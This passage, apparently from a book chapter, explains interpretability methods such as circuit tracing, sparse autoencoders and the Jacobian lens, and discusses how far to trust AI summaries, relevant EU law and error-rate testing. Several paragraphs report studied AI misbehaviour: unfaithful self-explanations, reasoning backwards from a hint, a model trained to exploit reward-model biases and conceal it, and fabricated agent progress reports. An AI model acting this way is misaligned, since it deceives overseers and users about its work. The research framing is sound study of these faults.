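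A probe can be accurate without showing what caused an error. If most of the unsupported claims in its training data concern obscure people, it may learn to recognise obscure names. It would then flag true claims about obscure people and miss false ones about celebrities. A developer can catch this by testing the probe on true and false claims about both obscure and famous people. To find out whether the activity a probe detects contributes to the errors, researchers have to change that activity and see whether the output changes.

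### From features to circuits

Circuit tracing tries to reconstruct the steps of the calculation. Single neurons are a poor starting point because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers instead train a second network to describe the activity using a large dictionary of patterns, called features, of which only a few are active at once:

activity ≈ strength 1 × pattern 1 + strength 2 × pattern 2 + …

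A network that learns to rebuild the activity this way is called a sparse autoencoder. People label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. If these are all about Texas, for example, the feature is labeled "Texas".

For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The method, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* introduces, has five steps:

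1. Train a replacement for the model's feed-forward networks, built from 30 million features.
2. Run it on one prompt, and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. Draw a graph of how the active features affect one another and the next token, and remove the weak links.
4. Group features with related meanings.
5. Suppress or swap a group in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph implies.

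Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answered "Austin". The graph contained a path from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to "Austin". When the researchers swapped the "Texas" features for "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". This test is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original.

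### Adding one way and describing another

Haiku used two parallel pathways to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the sum, with features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 and for a total near 92. The other used something like a memorised table to find the last digit, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to one ending in 5. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

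Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

The table feature was also active when the model had to supply the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in a list of references. The model apparently added the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began, to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does arithmetic and doesn't merely accompany it.

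The same method can show directly what researchers can only infer from hint tests. The researchers asked Haiku for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had got 4 as the final answer. Haiku can't work out that cosine directly. The graph showed that it worked backwards from the hint, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and presenting that as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other final answers, the supposed cosine changed to match. But the graph couldn't show why the model had used the hint, because the method takes the model's attention patterns as given.

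### How a familiar name can lead to a guess

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Haiku declines to answer. In a conversation with a user, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Features for well-known people and things suppress this group. When the user asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, these features suppressed the group and the model answered "basketball". The invented name Michael Batkin activated no such features, so the model replied that it couldn't find a record of him. When the researchers artificially turned on the "known answer" features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

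This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the features for known people, and these suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers suppressed the known-people features enough, the model declined to answer.

This fits the HalluHard finding that models guess more often about obscure real works than about invented ones, but the account is still partial. The researchers often had to activate the features much more strongly than the model itself does. Turning on the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline to answer the Michael Jordan question, so something else must also contribute to the decision.

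### Concepts a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a way to read internal activity as a list of words. Their Jacobian lens starts from the effect that a small change at one layer has on the model's final layer, for the current token and later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts:

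*J* = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in activity at this layer)

Here *J* is a table of numbers that converts activity at that layer into the form the model uses to choose its next token. Applying *J* gives each word in the vocabulary a score for how much the activity would generally make the model more likely to produce that word, now or later.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranked high in the middle layers. Swapping the internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in Haiku 4.5.

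A further experiment shows that a concept can be detectable in a model's activity even when the output doesn't depend on it. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal activity. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was about equally detectable in both tasks, but only the first task depended on it.

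Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest word directions at each token in Sonnet 4.5, except those for words the model was about to write. The model could still extract a phrase from a passage to answer a question about as well as before, but its summaries scored well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. The two tasks apparently use different internal resources, so a model that extracts phrases reliably may still fail at summarising. But the researchers measured task scores, not unsupported claims, so the experiment doesn't show that these directions keep summaries faithful.

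The removal harmed the model's performance on mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. This supports the view that a chain of thought can help the model reach its answer, because the written steps seem to replace values that the model would otherwise hold internally. Anthropic says in its public summary that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", but that claim is broader than the results, which come from fourteen tasks.

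The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it lists them without showing how they relate. A list containing "pier", "cracks" and "superficial" would look the same whether the model represented the cracks as superficial or as serious. Some lists also made no sense to the researchers.

### How much these methods explain

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are the successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does. The concepts the Jacobian lens identifies account for at most 10 percent of the variation in a model's activity.

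That percentage understates their importance for some tasks. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues split each internal representation of an unstated middle step into the part that the lens could read and the rest. The readable part made up roughly 10 to 15 percent of the representation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent when they swapped the rest. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) also found that a small part of a model's network can reproduce its most likely next tokens. Having fewer parts to examine makes it easier to look for an explanation, but someone still has to work out what those parts do.

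Several explanations, each a different combination of words, can fit the same activity equally well, because the Jacobian lens has more word directions than the activity has dimensions. Similarly, a walk to the north-east could be described as one step north-east or as a shorter step north followed by one east. Gurnee and colleagues prefer combinations of no more than about 25 words but acknowledge that this limit is somewhat arbitrary.

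Researchers have also proposed more than one explanation of how language models add. According to IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, researchers at MIT found that language models represent numbers as points on spirals and add them by rotation. This may be another description of the mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku, or different models may add differently. To choose between such accounts, researchers need an intervention for which the accounts predict different results.

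Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed in practical tests. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes, and partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on them a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found no consistent advantage over simple methods. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe promising early results that disappeared when they compared the autoencoders with stronger alternatives.

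A more basic problem is that the model may not use these features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of them. These results are a reason to distrust a feature's label until an intervention has confirmed it. They don't directly refute the circuits found in Haiku, which came from a related kind of network and passed tests on the original model.

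Time is another limit. Lindsey and colleagues say that understanding a graph usually takes one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments, and each graph explains a single token. Explaining every token of a 100-token summary would take 100 to 200 hours. If the success rate for prompts also applied to tokens, about 75 of the 100 graphs would yield no satisfying insight.

Most users can't apply these methods to the leading models, because the companies that make those models don't release the weights. Gradients, probes and circuit tracing all need access to the model's internal numbers. The public tool *circuit-tracer* also needs a model for which someone has already trained the replacement features. Outsiders can try the methods on open models, as *J-Space* does with a small example of the Jacobian lens, but they can't confirm Anthropic's results on Claude. With a closed model, a user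 can still remove or replace words in the input and run the model again.

### Finding faults with partial knowledge

An explanation that predicts where a model will fail can be useful even if it doesn't cover the whole model. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, studied models that write the digits of a sum from left to right. Each digit depends on whether the columns to its right produce a carry, but these models seemed to use only the next column to predict one.

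A language model adding 248 and 356 may start its answer with 5, although the sum is 604. The hundreds digit depends on whether the tens column produces a carry. Because 4 + 5 makes 9, it does so only if it receives a carry from the ones column, which is too far away for the model to take into account. With random digits, this ambiguity affects one column in ten when adding two numbers, and two in ten when adding three, because the carry can then be as large as 2. Baeumel and colleagues found that models failed where this explanation predicted, and an intervention on the circuit also supported it. A user who knows this can use a calculator for such sums without understanding anything else about the model.

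Internal methods can also test for a cause that a model has learned not to mention when asked for its reasons. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal this when asked. One bias was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. A feature related to these biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tested. Suppressing it and similar features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48 to 12 percent.

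Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to test why a training method worked. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They then tested it, without interruption, on progress reports about software bugs that an AI agent had fabricated. Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 internal directions for words such as "ethical" and "truth" raised the trained model's score to 0.22, but removing them from the untrained model left its score at 0.25. Most of the improvement on this test therefore depended on those directions. On a second test, removing similar directions reversed only part of the improvement.

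In each of these cases, the researchers had a particular fault or cause in mind. A search without one is harder, and finding nothing is weak evidence. Suppose a model has an even chance of containing a hidden fault, and the method would find such a fault a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability of a fault is:

(0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 0.43

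The search lowers the probability only from 50 to 43 percent. Lindsey and colleagues likewise warn that their method could easily miss computations that matter for safety, and that failing to find a problem should only modestly change an assessment of the model.

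## Deciding how far to trust the result

Few people who rely on a model's output can look inside the model. They see a text, sometimes with an explanation and a few links that can make them more willing to believe it. Explanations and links help only if they increase trust mainly in correct answers.

### How explanations and sources affect readers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional model called Theta. Each participant saw eight answers, half of them wrong. The researchers prepared the answers in advance so that they could add or remove an explanation and three clickable sources. The explanations gave supporting details for the answer, not an account of how the model reached it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which participants ended up agreeing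 with Theta.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2 | 78.2 | 73.4 | 79.9 |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2 | 82.8 | 68.2 | 76.9 |

When Theta gave no explanation or sources, participants agreed with its wrong answers more often than its right ones, probably because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Explanations also discouraged further questions. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, adding an explanation lowered the share of participants likely to ask a follow-up from 65.3 to 27.6 percent.

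Which addition is better depends partly on how often the model is right. If *q* is the share of right answers, the table implies these rates of correct final answers:

with an explanation = 0.782*q* + 0.172 × (1 − *q*)

with sources = 0.734*q* + 0.318 × (1 − *q*)

Explanations and sources produce equal numbers of correct final answers when *q*, the share of questions the model gets right, is about 0.75. If readers reacted to a better model in the same way, explanations would produce more correct answers above that point. But readers would also accept more of the model's errors than they would with sources, which matters when one error can do serious damage.

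Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time if they opened a source and 24.2 percent of the time if they didn't. More careful people may have been more likely to open one, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Even after opening a source, participants got nearly two-thirds of these questions wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Audits of deployed systems have found many worse citations.

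Visible contradictions also helped participants reject wrong answers. When asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, Theta wrongly answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which put Brazil's share at about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent when it didn't. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for some of this gap. Still, an editor who finds a contradiction should correct the answer or leave the contradiction visible, because hiding it removes a useful warning.

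Links can also raise people's trust in an answer when they are irrelevant to it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no links, some saw relevant ones, and some saw links chosen at random from other people's questions. Links raised trust by about 0.39 points, but making them random lowered it by 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13 over answers without links. The abstract reports that citations raised trust even when they were random, which is a strong description of such a small gain.

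When participants checked random links, they rated the answers no higher than answers without links, with averages of 7.55 and 7.73 respectively. But they checked the links on only 193 of 1,976 answers, and the study counted hovering over a link to see its address as checking it. A system with irrelevant links could therefore keep most of the benefit of appearing to have sources.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own. Suppose a model gives its answers an average probability of 60 percent, and 60 percent are right. If readers put the chance at 85 percent, the calibration gap is 25 points. There is also a discrimination gap if the model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than the readers' estimates do.

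In experiments with 301 people and three older models, readers overestimated the accuracy of answers with ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Some of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers chose many that the models were unsure about, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time. Readers may have expected them to perform as well as usual.

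Both gaps narrowed when the explanations opened with wording that matched the model's confidence, such as a statement that it was unsure. Developers who can read the token probabilities could add similar wording, but this won't help with errors that a model makes confidently.

### What happens when a reviewer reads the summary first

Many organisations rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes, but that person's judgement can depend on whether they read the summary or the source first. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people four Amazon products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or the reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers reversed the meaning of some summaries, changing "fast"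 autofocus to "slow", for example, to see what happened when a summary and the reviews disagreed.

Whichever people read first, the summary or the reviews, anchored their opinions. The reviews could still change an opinion formed from the summary, but the summary had less influence on people who had already read the reviews. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had affected them more. The experiment measured opinions about products, not how well people find errors, but it gives someone checking a summary a reason to read the source first and suggests that reading it second is still worthwhile.

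Reading the source first may not be enough if the reviewer then relies on memory. For *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno made two 25-second animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. ChatGPT and Gemini each summarised both clips five times. As TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* reports, each of the 20 summaries contained between 7 and 21 errors, and their average length was about 305 words. On average, they omitted 51.6 percent of the details the researchers considered central, and 19 of the 20 didn't mention the collision.

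According to Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, ChatGPT invented details in 70 percent of its summaries and Gemini in 50 percent, but critical inaccuracies appeared in 30 percent of ChatGPT's summaries and all of Gemini's. The models were summarising two short animations and may have misread the images, so these rates don't show how well either model summarises a written report.

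In the second part of the study, 328 people watched a clip and read a ChatGPT summary of it 24 to 48 hours later. Half read a version that named the right road sign, and half read one in which the researchers had changed the sign, for example from a yield sign to a stop sign. When asked which sign had been in the clip, 83.6 percent answered correctly after the accurate summary and 44.8 percent after the misleading one.

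The figures don't establish TecnoAndroid's conclusion that more than half of the misled group had acquired a false memory. Among people who read the accurate summary, 16.4 percent also got the sign wrong, so some of the misled group would probably have been wrong anyway. Everyone read a summary that named a sign, so the 38.8-point difference between the groups includes any help from the accurate summary as well as the harm from the wrong one. Some participants may also never have noticed the sign and taken their answer from the summary. Participants got 96.6 percent of control questions right, but someone could answer one about the time of day, for example, without having noticed a road sign.

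A reviewer approves the wrong sign whether the summary replaces a memory or fills a gap. A warning label didn't help, since 46.3 percent of the misled group answered correctly when they believed software had written the summary, and 43.4 percent when they believed a professional had. Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories* points out that psychologists have known for decades that later information can change what people recall, so AI summaries are a new way of producing a known effect. The effect isn't limited to video. Deccan Herald describes an earlier experiment in which misleading AI summaries of a story led to false memories and reduced how much readers remembered correctly.

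Small, plausible errors are the main danger. One American police report stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the software that drafted it had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. Any reviewer would catch that error, but could easily miss a report that says "stop sign" instead of "yield sign".

The experiment shows that a reviewer shouldn't check a summary from memory. It doesn't show that review fails when the source is open, because none of the participants could replay the clip while reading the summary. The reviewer should read the source and write down its essential points before seeing the summary, then compare each claim in the summary with the source. Someone who may have to give evidence about an event should write their own account before reading any summary of it.

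### Does trust require an explanation?

Atakishiyev and colleagues define trust as users' willingness to adopt a system and believe its conclusions, and they suggest that suitable explanations might increase it. In the experiment with Theta, explanations also increased belief in wrong answers, which is the problem with making increased trust the goal. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018) that people should aim to place trust well, which means trusting those who are honest, competent and reliable and refusing to trust those who aren't. To do this, they need evidence they can assess for themselves.

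A summary of the Mill Bridge memo can easily meet O'Neill's demand if it links each claim to the sentence that supports it. The reader can then judge the claims without knowing anything about the model. A rejected loan applicant has a harder time judging the bank's decision. The applicant can check whether the bank had the right income figure, but not whether it treats similar applicants alike. An independent auditor can compare thousands of decisions, but the applicant then needs some way to judge the auditor.

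In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for the stricter standard of using a model that people can follow from start to finish. She reasons that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because one that was always right could replace the model. Simple models often predict as well as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful categories. One of her examples is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts.

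Rudin's argument is strong for loans. A bank that has income, debts and missed payments in a table has little reason to let a language model decide. A readable rule can still be unfair, but if it includes the applicant's postcode, anyone can see that and object. Her standard is of little use for summaries, because nobody has written a readable set of rules that can summarise an arbitrary report well. The nearest equivalent, software that copies exact passages, often can't produce the text a reader needs.

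Alex John London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, defends the use of opaque systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding how it works. They relied on evidence that the drugs worked. Convincing theories about the body have also led doctors to use treatments that later proved useless or harmful in trials. London therefore asks for proof that a system is accurate in the setting where people will use it.

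Juan Durán and Nico Formanek develop a similar position, called computational reliabilism, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They argue that a person can be justified in believing the result of a calculation nobody can fully follow, if the process reliably gives correct results. Evidence of reliability includes tests against known cases, stable results when conditions change, the system's record of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

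Readers can judge how far to trust a model's summaries by its error rate, which a checker can estimate by comparing a sample of claims with their sources. Knowing how the model chose its words would add little. But a low error rate doesn't guarantee that a particular summary is right, so readers still need access to the source.

Reliability is harder to establish for decisions about people. Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 570 of them repay, a success rate of 95 percent. The bank never learns what the other 400 would have done. If 300 of them would have repaid, three-quarters of its rejections were mistakes, but its success rate would still be 95 percent. Even a complete record wouldn't show whether an individual decision was right. If the bank rejected someone because of a missed payment that belonged to another customer, that person needs to know the reason in order to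 contest the decision.

The reliabilists' argument is therefore stronger for summaries, while Rudin's is stronger for decisions about people when a readable model performs about as well as an opaque one. When only an opaque model is accurate enough for such a decision, the organisation owes the person evidence that the model is reliable and a reason for the decision that they can check and challenge.

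### What the law requires in Europe

European data protection law already gives people a right to some explanation of automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit too weak.

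The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula, or a description of every step in the calculation, would not be enough. A company might meet the requirement by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing rights.

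A bank could meet this standard by changing one fact in an application at a time and recording whether the decision changes. A language model's account of its reasons wouldn't be enough, because it may not describe the procedure the bank applied.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation. It applies when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and some police work. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, which might include summarising job applications, unless the tool profiles people. A summary that evaluates a candidate may well count as profiling.

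The Act also requires high-risk systems to have human oversight. Under Article 14, the people responsible must be able to ignore or reverse a system's output and must be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Clubic's *L'IA vous fait croire à des événements qui n'ont jamais existé* argues that the memory study undermines this safeguard. The criticism is partly fair, since being told that software had written the summary didn't protect participants. But the researchers told them only who had supposedly written it and didn't train them in how such errors happen. Participants also couldn't consult the original video, which a sensible oversight procedure would allow.

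European lawmakers have postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and policing, until 2 December 2027. The right in Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before then. Data protection law, including the 2025 ruling, applies in the meantime.

Under a separate duty in Article 50, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that a machine produced it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this duty. The exception for reviewed text is reasonable only if the review is thorough. If a reviewer approves a summary from memory, without checking it against the source, it may be published with its errors and no label.

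In June 2026, the Munich Regional Court issued a preliminary ruling that Google was liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, according to CounterPunch, which cites a report in *Wired*. The court reasoned that the feature had misread material on the web and produced new statements instead of merely displaying links. The ruling doesn't settle the law elsewhere, but it suggests that linking to an accurate source may not protect a company that publishes a false AI summary.

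### Setting a tolerable error rate

Before testing a system, an organisation should work out how much harm an error could do. A wrong opening date in a newsletter about Mill Bridge might need only a correction, while a wrong weight limit could lead someone to drive a lorry across the bridge that is too heavy for it.

Where the harm has a price, checking a claim is worthwhile if the expected loss from leaving it unchecked is greater than the cost of the check:

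error rate × harm of one error > cost of one check

If a check costs £1 and an error costs £50, checking breaks even when 2 percent of claims are wrong (1 ÷ 50). Checking every claim saves money if the error rate is higher than that. If it is lower, the organisation can release most claims unchecked and accept the occasional error.

The organisation must then show that the true rate is low enough. Suppose it checks *n* randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. The highest error rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at 95 percent confidence, satisfies:

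(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

For small values of *p*, the solution is close to 3 ÷ *n*. With 300 claims it is about 1 percent, so 300 correct claims in a row are good evidence that the system makes at most about one error per 100 claims, but they don't show that it makes no errors.

Together, the two calculations mean that the organisation must check about 3 × (harm ÷ cost of a check) claims, and find them all correct, to show that the rate is below break-even. These checks cost about three times the harm of one error. At £1 a check, an error that costs £50 requires 150 checks for £150, and one that costs £10,000 requires 30,000 checks for £30,000. A company that publishes a million such claims a year might pay £30,000, but one that publishes 2,000 should check them all for £2,000.

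Some harms are too serious to accept in exchange for other benefits. If a wrong drug dose could kill a patient, someone should check every dose, however rarely the system makes mistakes.

### Testing a system before release

The test works only if nobody changes the system or the rules partway through. A workable procedure is:

1. Write down what counts as a claim and an error, the highest tolerable error rate, and the sample size.
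2. Separate out every claim that could cause serious harm, such as doses, legal deadlines and accusations. Check all of these.
3. Draw the sample at random from the remaining claims, using documents and questions like those the system will handle after release.
4. Have people compare each claim with the open source. An automatic detector can help them find the right passage, but its own errors make it unsuitable for the final verdict.
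5. Take a separate sample of whole documents and look for omissions, starting from a list of essential points in each source.
6. Calculate the range of error rates that fits the result, and release the system only if the top of the range is tolerable.

The range is often wider than people expect:

| Errors found | Claims checked | Error rates compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
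| 0 | 20 | up to 13.9% |
| 0 | 100 | up to 3.0% |
| 0 | 300 | up to 1.0% |
| 3 | 100 | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 3 | 300 | 0.2% to 2.9% |

If a check finds three errors in 100 claims, the system's true error rate could be higher or lower than 3 percent. If the tolerable rate is 1 percent, the system might still meet it, but the result gives no good reason to release the system. If the tolerable rate is 10 percent, the system passes.

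The first row matters when a sample mixes different kinds of claim. A sample of 300 claims with no errors might include only 20 about costs, so the error rate for costs could still be almost 14 percent. The same applies to groups of users. CounterPunch mentions a 2026 study at MIT in which chatbots gave less accurate answers to people with weaker English or less formal education. A test using only questions written by staff could therefore miss errors that other users would meet.

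These figures also assume that errors are independent. A model that misunderstands a document may get several claims about it wrong, so 300 claims from 30 summaries provide less evidence than one claim from each of 300 summaries. In the worst case, the claims in each summary would be either all correct or all wrong. Thirty summaries without errors would then provide only as much evidence as 30 independent claims, and the upper limit would be about 9.5 percent.

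Checkers make mistakes too. The organiser can measure this by planting known errors in some of the texts without telling the checkers which ones. If the checkers find 16 of 20 planted errors, they are catching about 80 percent. For a clean sample of 300, this raises the upper limit for the true error rate from 1 percent to about 1.25 percent (1 ÷ 0.8), and somewhat higher because the 80 percent is itself uncertain. Planted errors should be small and plausible, like the changed road sign.

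Developers who keep testing until they get a sample without errors will eventually get one by luck. A system with a true error rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of producing 300 correct claims in a row. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one clean sample is about 40 percent. After a failed test, the developers should fix a specific problem, draw a new sample and report every attempt. They also need a new test whenever they change the model, the prompt, the search component or the kind of document.

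### When to quote, check everything or avoid the model

Software should quote the source when the exact wording matters, as in contracts, court orders, safety instructions and disputed statements. A summary can still help the reader find the right passage, but the reader should act on the passage itself.

People should check every claim when a single error could do serious harm, or when there are too few texts to estimate the error rate reliably from a sample. This applies to most one-off documents. Someone deciding whether to close the bridge can't estimate the model's error rate from a single summary of the Mill Bridge memo, but they can read the memo in a few minutes and check the summary against it.

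An organisation shouldn't use a model for the task if nobody has the source, the time or the knowledge to check for harmful errors. Using one is also pointless if a proper check takes as long as writing the text. Police who need an officer's independent recollection of an incident shouldn't show the officer a generated summary first, because checking the summary later may not undo its effect on the officer's memory. If a bank can't give a rejected applicant a reason it has tested, it should make the decision with a rule its staff can read and the applicant can dispute.
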